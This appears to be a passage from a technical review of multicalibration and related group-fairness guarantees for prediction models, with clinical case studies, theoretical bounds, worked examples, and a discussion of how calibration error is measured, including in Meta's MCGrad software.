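- distributionally robust optimisation, which shifts weight during training towards the groups where the model is doing badly.

Pfohl and colleagues tried these methods on five prediction tasks, using records of 212,140 patients at Stanford and about 52,000 intensive care patients from two other databases. With few exceptions, none of them beat ordinary training, whether for the population overall, for the worst-off group or for each group. The exceptions were mostly small gains in calibration. They conclude that a hospital that wants better predictions for a group may have to collect more data on its members, or record features that predict their outcomes better.

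This is good evidence against putting much effort into those training methods. It is less informative about multicalibration, which Pfohl and colleagues didn't test, though they mention correcting calibration errors across groups as a direction for future work. They also defined groups by one attribute at a time, which they acknowledge could hide errors at intersections. A model can also be more accurate overall but more biased within groups. In a simulation in Ye and Li's *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), random forests often had a lower squared error than a linear model but larger errors in the averages for groups defined by gender and ethnicity.

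The low calibration errors in the Stanford results are less reassuring when the outcome is rare. For deaths in hospital, the average calibration error was 0.0027 overall and 0.0063 for patients aged 18 to 29. But only 0.69% (0.0069) of those young patients died, so the error was almost as large as the risk. Separate models reduced that error by 0.0030, one of the few clear gains in the study.

### Proportional multicalibration

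Any absolute tolerance has this problem. A multicalibration algorithm with α = 0.01 could leave an average error of 0.0063 uncorrected. If the 1% tolerance in the COVID study meant one percentage point, it was about ten times the death rate among patients under 60, which was 3 deaths in 3,091 patients.

La Cava, Lett and Wan proposed proportional multicalibration in 2023 to deal with this. They had emergency departments in mind, where a model predicts early in a visit whether the patient will need a hospital bed. The definition divides the calibration error by the outcome rate. For every group S in C and every bin of predictions,

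|average outcome − average prediction| / average outcome ≤ α,

where both averages are over the members of S whose predictions fall in the bin. Outcome rates can't exceed 1, so a predictor that meets this condition is also multicalibrated with the same α. The condition is much stricter where the outcome is rare.

Suppose two groups of patients both get a predicted admission rate of 0.10. With an absolute tolerance of 0.05, the true rate could be 0.05 in one group and 0.15 in the other, a threefold difference. A doctor who noticed this would distrust the score for one of the groups. With a proportional tolerance of 10%, both true rates must lie between 0.091 and 0.111, so they can differ by a factor of at most 1.22.

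Base rates can differ widely between groups of patients. At Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, 38.8% of emergency visits by White patients ended in admission, compared with 13.7% of visits by Black patients. An error of 0.05 in the predicted probability of admission is about an eighth of the rate for White patients and more than a third of the rate for Black patients.

The price is more data. To estimate a rate p to within a fraction α of itself with 95% confidence takes roughly

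n = 3.84 × (1 − p) / (p × α²)

people. With α = 0.1, that is about 600 people at a rate of 38.8% and 2,400 at a rate of 13.7%. At the 0.69% death rate of the young Stanford patients, it is about 55,000, more than twice as many as the 24,638 in the database, and that is before dividing them into bins. As the rate approaches zero, the number grows without limit, so any practical version has to ignore the lowest risks or relax the tolerance for them. The proportional definition is right about what matters to a patient at low risk, but for rare outcomes a hospital will seldom have enough data to check it.

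### Emergency admissions by race and gender

Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, used ordinary multicalibration to ask whether correcting for race and gender separately is enough. They had data on 160,016 visits to Beth Israel and 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital. At Beth Israel there were ten intersectional groups, from five ethnic or racial categories and two genders. The algorithm aimed for an error of at most 0.01 in every bin and skipped groups with less than 0.1% of the visits. The table gives the expected calibration error on test data, averaged over the intersectional groups:

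| Hospital | No correction | Each attribute separately | Intersections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Israel | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Boston Children's | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |

Correcting for intersections helped more than correcting for single attributes, and the AUROC stayed within 0.01 of the original. A different method, which trained models to miss fewer admissions in the worst-off group, showed the same pattern at Beth Israel. The average share of admissions missed fell from 14.2% to 13.2% with single attributes and to 12.5% with intersections.

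But much of the calibration error remained. The algorithm's target was 0.01, but the average error on new data was 0.065. For Black women at Beth Israel, the error was 0.102 after correcting for single attributes and 0.089 after correcting for intersections. These errors are large given that only 13.7% of Black patients' visits end in admission. Black patients accounted for nearly 42,000 visits, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the main reason. It is probably the main reason for the error among American Indian or Alaska Native men, who made up 0.1% of visits. Their error after correction was 0.097, with a 95% interval from 0.033 to 0.159.

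The study reports very small p-values for most of these improvements. The p-values come from 100 random splits of the same visits into training and test data, so they show that the improvements don't depend on a lucky split. They are weaker evidence that the improvements would recur with new patients.

### Patients who leave before the outcome is known

Many clinical scores predict whether an event will happen within five or ten years, but some patients move away or leave the study before then. Their outcomes are censored, meaning that nobody knows whether the event occurred in time. The correction algorithms need an outcome for every patient, and leaving out the censored patients would bias the averages.

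*Multicalibration for Modeling Censored Survival Data with Universal Adaptability* (2024) gets around this with pseudo-observations, a standard tool in survival analysis. First estimate the share of all n patients who survive to year ten, using a method that allows for censoring. Then leave out patient i and estimate it again. The patient's pseudo-observation is

n × (estimate with everyone) − (n − 1) × (estimate without patient i).

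If nobody is censored, the pseudo-observation is 1 for a survivor and 0 for anyone else. If instead one of five patients dies in year 2, one leaves in year 4, one dies in year 6 and two survive past year 10, the standard estimate of ten-year survival is 4/5 × 2/3 = 0.533. Without the patient who left, it is 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.5. That patient's pseudo-observation is 5 × 0.533 − 4 × 0.5 = 0.67, which matches the fraction of patients still under observation after year 4 who survived to year 10 (two of three). The algorithm can then treat the pseudo-observations as outcomes and correct the predictions in the usual way.

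There is some disagreement about whether to correct survival models after training. *In-Training Multicalibrated Survival Analysis for Healthcare via Constrained Optimization* (2025) argues that MCBoostSurv, an earlier program that does this, loses some discrimination in exchange for multicalibration. The paper proposes GRADUATE, a model that builds the multicalibration requirement into training. The Clalit and Boston studies found no such loss, so post-processing doesn't always cause it, but it can happen if the algorithm runs too long and starts to fit noise. Ye and Li find a trade-off between calibration and overall accuracy, and recommend stopping early to control it.

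### Causes, and routine use

All these methods close a gap without identifying its cause. *Against reflexive recalibration* objects to this practice, which is much older than multicalibration. For example, when the Framingham heart-risk model overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women, researchers replaced the model's average risk factors and event rate with local ones, and didn't discuss why it had been wrong for those groups.

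The reason for a gap between a group's predicted and recorded outcomes can determine whether a correction helps or harms. If a group has fewer heart attacks than predicted because its members are healthier, lowering their scores is right. If doctors fail to record half of the group's heart attacks, the same correction halves the scores of people whose risk was estimated properly, and puts some of them below the treatment threshold. The Boston models may also have learned from biased labels, as in the court example where arrests count as reoffending, because they predict what doctors decided. Black patients may have had a lower admission rate because more of them came with minor complaints, or because doctors sent home some who should have stayed. A clinician can investigate the causes of one gap or ten, but nobody is likely to do so for each of several hundred groups.

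Clalit's COVID score appears to be the only one of these corrected scores to have reached routine use, and its correction covered only average risk by age and by sex. No widely used clinical score appears to be multicalibrated in the full sense. Hospitals that check calibration by group tend to use the older method of checking one attribute at a time. For instance, *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* examines the MUST-Plus model in a large healthcare system separately by race, gender, hospital, hospital type and insurance type.

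## What the guarantees imply for error and decisions within each group, 2021 to 2026

A predictor can be right on average for a group, and even calibrated there, without distinguishing between its members, like the lender who gave a whole community its average repayment rate. Such a predictor can lead to poor yes-or-no decisions. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 200 patients with diabetes return within 30 days, and a predictor gives all 200 a probability of 0.5. A nurse who has to guess yes or no for each patient from these predictions alone will be wrong half the time. If 90 of the returning patients had an earlier admission, compared with 10 of the others, a rule based only on earlier admissions gets 180 of the 200 right.

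The predictor passes unless C also contains a test that separates these patients, such as "diabetic with an earlier admission".

### From right averages to few mistakes

Kim and colleagues turned this observation into a bound on classification error. They assume that a person's features fully determine the outcome, and count a mistake when the prediction is on the wrong side of 1/2. Let S be a group that makes up at least a fraction γ of the population. The ideal test for S equals +1 for members without the outcome, −1 for members with it, and 0 for everyone else. If some test in C differs from the ideal test by at most τ on average over the population, a multiaccurate predictor satisfies

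error on S ≤ 2(α + τ)/γ.

The bound follows from multiplying the ideal test by f(x) − y. The product is |f(x) − y| for every member of S, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel. Multiaccuracy limits the expectation for the test in C to α, and replacing that test with the ideal one adds at most τ. The average of |f(x) − y| over S is therefore at most (α + τ)/γ. Each misclassified member has an error of at least 1/2, so the misclassification rate in S is at most twice that average.

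The bound is loose. With α and τ at 0.01 and γ at 0.1, the theorem guarantees only that the predictor's error is at most 40%. Yet a yes-or-no rule for this group can reach a τ of 0.01 only by classifying 95% of the members correctly, so C contains a rule with 5% error.

Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, restate the bound as four times the best rule's error plus 2α/γ. This guarantees nothing better than guessing once the best rule is wrong about one member in eight. They also show that a better proof could not remove the problem entirely. Suppose 100 people all have the outcome and a rule is right about 90 of them. A predictor gives a 0 to the ten people the rule gets wrong and to ten it gets right, and a 1 to everyone else. In the test based on this rule, the contributions from the two sets of ten have opposite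 signs and cancel. The predictor has a multiaccuracy error of zero but makes twice as many mistakes as the rule.

A calibration check would expose this predictor, since everyone with a prediction of 0 has the outcome. The proposition's other weakness is that it assumes features determine outcomes, and calibration can't help with that. If every member of a group has a true probability of 0.3, every rule is wrong at least 30% of the time, and four times 30% is more than 100%. Most medical outcomes are uncertain in this way, so a more sensible goal for them is to do about as well on each group as the best available rule.

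### Competing with the best rule on every group

Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, made this goal precise. Fix a loss, such as the share of people misclassified, a class H of benchmark rules and a collection G of groups. Write L(f | g) for the average loss of f on group g. Multi-group learning requires a single predictor f with

L(f | g) ≤ (lowest L(h | g) of any rule h in H) + ε for every g in G.

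The best rule can differ between groups. Suppose H contains straight-line boundaries in a plot of two features, and a large group and a small group each have a different line that classifies them almost perfectly. Ordinary training may choose the large group's line and leave the small group with most of the errors. Multi-group learning rules out that choice because another line in H does much better on the small group.

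If the groups don't overlap, using each group's own line solves the problem. When they do overlap, some people fall under two lines that disagree. For ordinary classification error, predicting each person's more likely outcome still works, because it is best for every individual and hence for every group. Other losses can make the goal impossible. Rothblum and Yona consider losses for which the best prediction for any one person is always unique. They prove that such a loss allows the guarantee for every choice of H and G exactly when that prediction depends only on the person's own features and outcome probability.

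The average of the false positive rate and the false negative rate fails this condition, as Blum and Lykouris had shown in 2019. Minimising that average on a group means labelling a person positive when their probability exceeds the group's overall rate. Someone with a probability of 0.3 may belong both to a group with a rate of 0.1 and to a group with a rate of 0.5. The best label for this person is positive in the first group and negative in the second, so a single classifier cannot give the best label for both.

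Multi-group learning is also stricter than minimising the worst group's error, a common goal in robust training. Suppose the best rule for one group misclassifies 40% of its members, and the best rule for another misclassifies 5%. A classifier with a 40% error on both groups has the lowest possible worst-group error, but it fails multi-group learning because its error on the second group is 35 points higher than necessary. *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM* (2023), which studies classifiers that must withstand tampered inputs, uses a worst-group benchmark and notes that it is weaker than the multi-group one.

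### A list of exceptions

Tosh and Hsu give a simple algorithm, Prepend, that builds a list of exceptions:

1. Start with the rule in H that has the lowest error on all the training data.
2. Search for a group g and a rule h such that h beats the current list on g by at least the tolerance.
3. If there is such a pair, put "for members of g, use h" at the front of the list.
4. Repeat until the search finds nothing.

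The first entry in the list that applies to a person determines their classification, even when the rules for different groups conflict.

The algorithm must stop because each new exception changes predictions only for members of one group and lowers their error by at least ε. The overall error therefore falls by at least ε times the group's share of the population. If the initial error is 20%, the tolerance ε is 0.05 and the smallest group is 1/256 of the population, the list can have at most 1,024 exceptions.

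The order of the entries matters, and it depends on what happens where groups overlap. Imagine two hospitals, each with 300 patients who have one of three infections, A, B or C. The only rules are "treat for A" and "treat for B", and the groups are people with diabetes and people with kidney disease:

| Patients (100 of each kind) | Hospital 1: A / B / C | Hospital 2: A / B / C |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes only | 75 / 25 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
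| Kidney disease only | 0 / 100 / 0 | 25 / 75 / 0 |
| Both | 25 / 0 / 75 | 0 / 25 / 75 |

At Hospital 1, the algorithm starts with "treat for B", which is wrong for 175 patients, all of them diabetic. "Treat for A" is wrong for only 100 of the 200 diabetics, so the algorithm puts "diabetics: treat for A" at the front of the list. The list is now wrong for 100 diabetics, which equals the benchmark, and for 75 of the 200 kidney patients, which beats the benchmark of 100, so the algorithm stops.

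At Hospital 2, the same list would be wrong for 125 kidney patients, or 12.5 percentage points more than the best rule. The exception for kidney patients has to come first there. Yet the two hospitals look identical group by group, since each rule makes the same number of mistakes among diabetics at both hospitals, and the same number among kidney patients. Tosh and Hsu use these proportions to prove that the group sizes and each rule's error on each group are not enough to determine the right order. Prepend succeeds because it measures the error of the whole current list at every step.

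Taking a majority vote among the rules for a person's groups doesn't work in general either. The vote has low error on every group if H contains a perfect rule for each one, but Tosh and Hsu give an example without perfect rules in which every such vote leaves some group's error more than 25 points above the benchmark. They also describe a randomised predictor that needs little more data than training on each group alone, though it is harder to build and explain than a list. It is unclear whether any of their algorithms avoids searching through all pairs of groups and rules. With 62,200 groups and 1,000 rules, that search would cover 62.2 million pairs in each round.

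A low benchmark makes the guarantee weak. Rothblum and Yona warn that an institution could discriminate by filling H with rules that are bad for a particular group, or by deleting the features that would identify the group. Sometimes group membership cannot be determined from the features. Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2024), in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations*, treat groups as clusters in the population and count a person's error towards each cluster in proportion to the probability of belonging to it. Their method makes predictions that are calibrated under every plausible clustering, even when the clusters overlap too much to be identified reliably.

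### One predictor for many decisions

Multi-group learning fixes the loss before training, but an institution may use one model for decisions where errors have very different consequences. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts infection. Letting someone go for a walk carries a different risk from letting them work in a nursing home, and future treatments may carry risks that nobody can foresee during training.

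If the true probabilities are known, a change in the losses only requires a new decision threshold. When a false alarm has loss a and a missed case has loss b, one should treat everyone whose probability exceeds a/(a + b). That threshold is 0.5 when the losses are equal and 0.1 when the loss from a missed case is nine times as large. A classifier trained for one set of losses may have discarded information that another set requires. Suppose that the true probability is x₁/(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are two positive features. The probability exceeds 0.5 when x₁ > x₂, and it exceeds 0.1 when 9x₁ > x₂. These boundaries have different slopes, so moving the threshold on a single weighted sum of the features can't produce both.

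An omnipredictor avoids retraining. Given a family of losses and a class C of competing rules, it is a predictor f such that, for every loss ℓ in the family, some simple decision rule k satisfies

E[ℓ(y, k(f(x)))] ≤ (lowest E[ℓ(y, c(x))] of any c in C) + ε.

The rule k depends on the loss and takes only the prediction as input, so nobody needs to return to the data. Gopalan and colleagues prove that every predictor multicalibrated on C is an omnipredictor for essentially all convex losses that change gradually with the action. A loss is convex if the loss from an average of two actions is never more than the average of their losses. The result covers squared error, logistic loss and yes-or-no decisions with any fixed penalties for the two kinds of mistake.

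The core of the argument concerns people who receive the same prediction. Suppose 100 people have a prediction of 0.3, 30 of them have the outcome, and the loss is 9 for a missed case and 1 for a false alarm. A competing rule in C treats 40 of them. Because the predictor is multicalibrated on the people this rule treats, 30% of those 40 have the outcome, and so do 30% of the other 60. The rule therefore produces 28 false alarms and 18 missed cases, for a total loss of 190. Treating all 100 gives a loss of 70, and treating none gives 270. The rule's loss is a weighted average of these two, 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 270 = 190, so it can't be lower than the smaller one. Since 0.3 is above the treatment threshold of 0.1, the decision based on the predictor is to treat everyone, which gives the smaller loss.

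Some rules choose a graded action, such as a dose, instead of yes or no. Because the loss is convex, the proof can take the people with the same prediction and replace the rule's actions with two averages, one over those with the outcome and one over those without it, without raising the expected loss. Multicalibration makes the two averages nearly equal, because the rule's action is almost uncorrelated with the outcome among these people. The rule therefore does almost no better than a single action for all of them, and k chooses the best single action. Adding up over all prediction values gives the theorem.

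The guarantee compares the predictor only with rules in C. In the earlier table of sex and age, predicting 0.3 for all 1,000 people is multicalibrated for single attributes. Suppose a missed case has a loss of 2 and a false alarm a loss of 1, so the threshold for treatment is 1/3. Since 0.3 is below this, the predictor implies treating nobody, for a total loss of 600. Treating only the men gives a loss of 650, as does any other rule that uses one attribute. Treating the older men and the younger women gives a loss of 500, but that rule isn't in C. Similarly, if C contains a weighted score but not rules such as "treat if the score exceeds 5", multicalibration doesn't guarantee that the predictor does as well as those rules.

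Omniprediction by itself gives a guarantee only for the whole population. To extend it to every group, Gopalan and colleagues multicalibrate on all products of a group and a rule, such as "diabetic and had an earlier admission". The predictor then does about as well on each group as the best rule for that group, under any loss in the family, and the loss may differ between groups. A hospital could use different losses for patients of different ages, for example, because they tolerate a treatment differently. For 62,200 groups and 1,000 rules, taking products raises the logarithm of the number of tests only from 11 to 18, so computation is again a bigger problem than data.

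### Low-degree multicalibration

Full multicalibration requires checking every bin of predictions in every group, and the number of bins rises sharply when there are more than two possible outcomes. A model that predicts one of ten diagnoses outputs ten probabilities that add up to 1. With bins of width 0.1, there are 48,620 combinations to check in each group, compared with ten for a yes-or-no outcome.

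*Low-Degree Multicalibration*, by Gopalan and colleagues, replaces the bins with powers of the prediction. Degree 1 is multiaccuracy. Degree 2 adds the requirement

|E[c(x) · f(x) · (y − f(x))]| ≤ α,

degree 3 adds the same condition with f(x)², and so on. Every level implies the ones below it. Full multicalibration implies them all, though with a looser tolerance.

Degree 2 is already a large improvement on multiaccuracy because it rules out overconfidence. If the error is exactly zero, then on every group

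0 ≤ E[c · (p* − f)²] = E[c · p*²] − E[c · f²],

so the predictions vary no more within the group than the true probabilities do. For the earlier group whose members all have a true probability of 1/2 but receive ones and zeros at random, the degree-2 expression, taken within the group, is 0.5 × 1 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.25. A predictor that passes has to give all these people nearly the same prediction. Degree 2 also ensures that the predictor's squared error is about as low as that of any function in C, so for this particular loss the omniprediction guarantee doesn't need full multicalibration.

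A predictor can satisfy degree-2 multicalibration and still be wrong for part of a group. Suppose a group splits equally between predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the true rates are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. The residuals are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1. They add up to zero, and so do their products with the predictions (0.02 − 0.10 + 0.08). The predictor therefore passes degree 2, even though a third of the group has a risk of 0.3 and a prediction of 0.5. It fails degree 3 only if the tolerance is below 0.006.

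The known bounds on the data needed grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes for full multicalibration, but only linearly for multicalibration of a fixed degree. The difference is smaller for yes-or-no outcomes, though Gopalan and colleagues also saw an advantage in an experiment with a few thousand examples.

### Calibrated multiaccuracy

Another compromise is to require multiaccuracy on C but calibration only over the whole population. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues introduced this as calibrated multiaccuracy in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) and showed that it is enough for many of the decisions that had seemed to need multicalibration.

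Their argument uses simulated outcomes, like the coin flips in the medical board example. For those outcomes the predictor is exactly right, so decisions based on it cost no more than those of any competing rule. The comparison carries over to the real population if replacing simulated outcomes with real ones barely changes either cost. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) states this as two lemmas:

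- The cost of the predictor's own decisions depends only on the prediction and the outcome, so overall calibration keeps it the same.
- The cost of a competing rule c changes by E[(ℓ(1, c(x)) − ℓ(0, c(x))) · (y − f(x))], which is a multiaccuracy test.

If c is a yes-or-no rule, the difference between the two losses takes only two values, so multiaccuracy for c and a correct overall average make the whole expression small for any bounded loss, convex or not. For the losses used in linear and logistic regression, the difference is −c(x), so multiaccuracy on C is again enough. For graded rules and other losses, C has to include further tests, such as whether c(x) lies in a given interval.

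The algorithm alternates between correcting for multiaccuracy and recalibrating the predictions. Both steps bring the predictor closer to the true probabilities, so recalibration doesn't undo the progress made by the corrections. If the weak learner finds correlations of size σ, the algorithm calls it on the order of 1/σ² times, the same as for multiaccuracy. The bound for multicalibration is of order 1/(α²σ⁴). When α and σ are both 0.05, the bounds are 400 and 64 million calls, ignoring constants. These are worst cases, so the difference may be smaller in practice. In preliminary experiments by Gopalan and colleagues, the resulting predictor matched or beat the best linear predictor designed for each of several common losses.

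*Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) extends the approach to numerical outcomes by predicting several statistics of the outcome, such as its moments, and making those predictions calibrated and multiaccurate. In *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) list two results in complexity theory that had relied on multicalibration and now need only calibrated multiaccuracy, which is weaker. One is about finding the inputs on which every simple rule does barely better than guessing, and the other is about using repeated samples to tell two sources of data apart. They also prove that calibrated multiaccuracy requires less data than multicalibration if the predictor may randomise, of order 1/ε^(5/2) instead of 1/ε³ for moderately many groups. Even so, calibrated multiaccuracy can be an indirect route to good decisions. *Sample-Efficient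 Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) finds a tension between calibration and multiaccuracy and uses it to derive a lower bound on the difficulty of achieving both.

In 2022 it was an open question which of multicalibration's fairness properties calibrated multiaccuracy preserves. Calibration within groups is not one of them, as these two groups of 500 people show:

| | Prediction 0.2 | Prediction 0.8 |
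|---|---|---|
| Group A | 75 of 250 (0.3) | 175 of 250 (0.7) |
| Group B | 25 of 250 (0.1) | 225 of 250 (0.9) |
| Everyone | 100 of 500 (0.2) | 400 of 500 (0.8) |

The average prediction is right for each group, and the predictions are calibrated overall, but people with low scores have three times as much risk in group A as in group B. Suppose a missed case counts as a loss of 3 and a false alarm as a loss of 1, so a clinic treats anyone with a score above 0.25. Using the predictor gives a total loss of 400, compared with 500 for treating everyone, 1,500 for treating nobody and 1,000 for treating only one of the groups. But group A bears 300 of the 400, and treating everyone in group A would reduce its loss to 250.

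### Choosing a guarantee

The weakest guarantee that serves a purpose is usually the best choice, because it leaves more data for each check. The table assumes that C contains the relevant groups and rules:

| Purpose | Sufficient guarantee |
|---|---|
| Forecasting totals for each group, such as hospital beds | Multiaccuracy |
| Making decisions for a whole population when costs may change | Calibrated multiaccuracy |
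| Preventing overconfident distinctions within groups, especially with many possible outcomes | Degree-2 multicalibration |
| Keeping mistakes low on every group when the loss is known | Multi-group learning |
| Acting on a person's probability when their group is known, or changing costs group by group | Multicalibration |

Clinical risk scores mostly belong in the last row, since a doctor can see a patient's age and sex and needs the score to mean the same thing for everyone. But a hospital with one fixed treatment threshold doesn't need full multicalibration. If the average prediction in each group is right both for patients above the threshold and for those below it, then reversing the decision for everyone in either set can't improve on the score's decisions. This takes two bins per group instead of ten, so each bin has on average five times as many patients.

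## How multicalibration error is measured on real data

The guarantees so far concern averages over a whole population, but a hospital checking its model has only a test set. It must estimate each group's calibration error from that group's members in the test set, then report the largest estimate. When there are many noisy estimates, the largest is often large because of the noise.

Suppose that 1,000 groups have 400 members each, everyone's true risk is one half, and the model predicts 0.5 for everyone. The predictions are exactly right, so the model's multicalibration error is zero. In a single group, the observed rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025 and typically differs from 0.5 by 0.02. But about one group in 1,000 will be off by 3.3 standard errors or more, so the largest gap will typically be between 0.08 and 0.09. If the groups have ten members each, about two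 of the 1,000 will consist of ten people with the same outcome, a gap of 0.5. These figures assume independent groups. When groups share members, their errors are correlated, which lowers the maximum somewhat.

### Binned and smoothed errors

The usual measure for a single group is the expected calibration error (ECE), which the University of Washington's *Comparing Calibration Error Metrics* defines as

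ECE(f) = Σ_v Pr[f(x) = v] · |E[y | f(x) = v] − v|.

For the hospital with three levels of risk, the formula gives 0.05, the same as the earlier size-weighted sum. Most models rarely give two people the same prediction, so software applies the formula to bins of similar predictions instead. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), Hansen, Devic and colleagues used ten bins of equal width and reported the largest ECE among the 10 to 20 groups in each dataset.

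The measured error depends on where the bin boundaries fall. Suppose half of a group is certain to have the outcome, the other half is certain not to, and the model predicts 0.5 for everyone. The ECE is zero. If the predictions change to 0.501 for the first half and 0.499 for the second, they are slightly more accurate, but ten bins with a boundary at 0.5 now give an ECE of 0.499. A single bin from 0.45 to 0.55 would still give zero.

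Narrow bins also add noise, because ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's error, so chance errors can't cancel across bins. A perfectly calibrated group of 400, with predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, has an ECE of about 0.05 with ten bins and about 0.10 with 40. MCGrad, Meta's open-source multicalibration software, uses 40 bins by default, according to its *Metrics Module* documentation. Wide bins can understate the error. With only one bin, the hospital's ECE falls from 0.05 to zero.

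Smoothed ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced in 2023, replaces the bins with weights that fall off gradually. Roughly, it computes

∫ |E[K(t − f(x)) · (y − f(x))]| dt,

where K is a bell-shaped curve with an area of 1. People with predictions of 0.499 and 0.501 now count almost equally at every point t, so their errors nearly cancel and the small change in predictions hardly matters. The user has no bin width to choose, and Hansen and colleagues recommend this version. It still can't resolve errors of opposite sign at neighbouring predictions, and it is still above zero for a calibrated group in a finite sample.

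On small datasets, the measure used can change which method seems best. In one case with about 10,000 people, a multicalibration algorithm lowered a decision tree's largest ECE in any group from 0.26 to 0.16, but lowered its largest smoothed ECE only from 0.17 to 0.16. On image and language datasets with more than 100,000 examples, Hansen and colleagues found no case where the measure changed the choice of model.

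### The cumulative measure

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, reject both bins and kernel smoothing. They cite a proof by Lee and colleagues that such methods must trade statistical confidence against resolution. Their own measure works as follows for a group of n people:

1. Sort the members by prediction.
2. Going from the lowest prediction to the highest, keep a running total of outcome minus prediction, divided by n.
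3. Let D be the highest value of the running total minus the lowest, counting the starting value of zero. This equals the largest total error over any interval of predictions, divided by n.
4. Divide D by σ = √(Σ f(x)(1 − f(x))) / n, the standard deviation of the final total if the group is calibrated.

In the hospital, the running total rises to 0.025 over the patients with a prediction of 0.1, is still 0.025 after those with 0.3, and returns to zero after those with 0.8. If we ignore random movements within each level, D is 0.025. This is half the ECE, because D counts the error in one interval, while the ECE adds the errors at 0.1 and 0.8. Since σ is 0.0118, D is 2.1 standard deviations.

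The cumulative measure can miss an error that a well-placed bin would catch, because it divides by the noise in the whole group even when the error is confined to a small part of it. In this example, the 200 patients with a prediction of 0.8 had 25 fewer readmissions than predicted, which is 4.4 standard errors when those patients are tested separately.

To combine the groups, Guy and colleagues take

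M = max over groups k of D_k × σ_0 / σ_k,

where σ_0 is the standard deviation for the whole population. They tested the measure on a model that predicts whether a Californian household has a tablet computer, using a quarter of 134,094 households as test data. A random procedure generated up to 1,000 groups. It started with everyone, split on a randomly chosen feature, kept one side at random, and continued until fewer than ten households remained.

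| | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| D for the whole population | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| M | 0.057 | 0.017 |
| Largest D without dividing by σ | 0.41 | 0.53 |

Recalibration greatly improved the model, but the unadjusted maximum rose. In the groups that produced the maxima before and after recalibration, even a perfectly calibrated model would have produced values of about 0.2 by chance. Guy and colleagues call the unadjusted maximum completely useless. That is fair when groups can have as few as ten members, but too harsh when there are twenty groups with thousands of members each.

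Because σ_k shrinks with the square root of the group's size, M multiplies each group's error by roughly the square root of the group's share of the population. This is a compromise between ignoring group size and weighting in proportion to it. For example, an error of 0.2 in a group that makes up 1% of the population counts as 0.02 in M, but as 0.002 in the size-weighted sum from the section on definitions.

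M can be much smaller than the worst group's own error. According to MCGrad's documentation, a relative error of 20% with an outcome rate of 10% means that predictions in the worst group are off by two percentage points. But the MCGrad source code multiplies by σ_0, as in the formula for M, so if the worst group is 1% of the population, its own D is about 20 points. The software also gives every group's raw error, which a report on the worst group should use.

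### Large errors and strong evidence

*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) uses the cumulative measure D to estimate how large the miscalibration is, and D/σ to measure how strong the evidence for it is. Two models can both have a D of 0.05 and predictions near one half. If one is tested on about 40,000 people and the other on 400, D is 20 standard deviations for the first but only 2 for the second, which could easily be due to chance.

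Strong evidence of an error doesn't imply that the error is large. With ten million people, an error of 0.002 is about 13 standard deviations, though it would rarely matter. Maximizing D/σ over groups finds the group with the strongest evidence of error, which may be a large group with a trivial error, while a small group with a serious error goes unreported.

The usual rule of two standard deviations doesn't work for D, because D is already the largest error over all intervals. MCGrad's documentation says in one place that values above 2 suggest miscalibration, and in another that values above 5 are strong evidence of it. Under the chance distribution in its code, a calibrated group exceeds 2 about 18% of the time. The largest value among 1,000 independent calibrated groups is typically about 3.8.

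MCGrad reports the p-value of the worst group without adjusting for the number of groups. According to its documentation, the groups overlap heavily, so a standard correction would be too strict and would miss real errors. The overlap does reduce the problem, but a value of 3.8 has an unadjusted p-value of about 0.0006, which readers would take as near-proof that the model is flawed when it may be perfect. A threshold of 5 is much safer, because even 62,200 independent calibrated groups would produce only about 0.14 false alarms on average.

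That calculation fails for small groups with rare outcomes. Suppose ten people each have a true risk of 0.01 and a prediction of 0.01. If two of them have the outcome, D is about 6 standard deviations, yet this happens by chance in about 0.4% of such groups. MCGrad's default minimum of ten members is therefore too low for rare outcomes.

### When checking is harder than learning

When there are too many groups to check one by one, a regulator needs a learning algorithm to find the worst one, as the 2017 algorithm does. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) proves that finding this group can be harder than training a multicalibrated predictor.

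The difficulty is that the definition adds up the absolute values of a group's errors over all prediction values. If the regulator knew which predictions were too high and which too low, the absolute values would disappear and finding the worst group would be an ordinary learning problem. But a predictor with m different values allows 2^m combinations of signs, so trying them all takes 1,024 searches for ten values and about 10^30 for 100. Okoroafor shows that a fast method for closely approximating the error would solve a well-known hard problem, dividing a network's nodes into two sets so that as many links as possible run between them. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method can closely approximate the error for some group classes, even when each search is fast.

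This is compatible with efficient training because a training algorithm can keep the error low by construction, without calculating it, whereas a regulator has to measure the error of whatever predictor it receives.

Data is a smaller obstacle. Estimating the size-weighted error to within ε takes on the order of (d + m)/ε² labelled people, up to logarithmic factors, where m is the number of prediction values and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class of groups is. For 62,200 groups, d is at most 15. With d = 15, ten prediction values and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 10,000 people, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

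A regulator can also settle for a rougher estimate, which takes fewer than 4m searches and is within a factor of √m of the true error, or about 3 for ten prediction values. Or it can measure the swap error, which uses the worst group for each prediction value separately. This takes only 2m searches, and the swap error is never below the ordinary error, so a low swap error is enough to pass a model. However, the swap error can be up to m times the ordinary error, and the known method for measuring it needs data of order md/ε², or 60,000 people in the same example.

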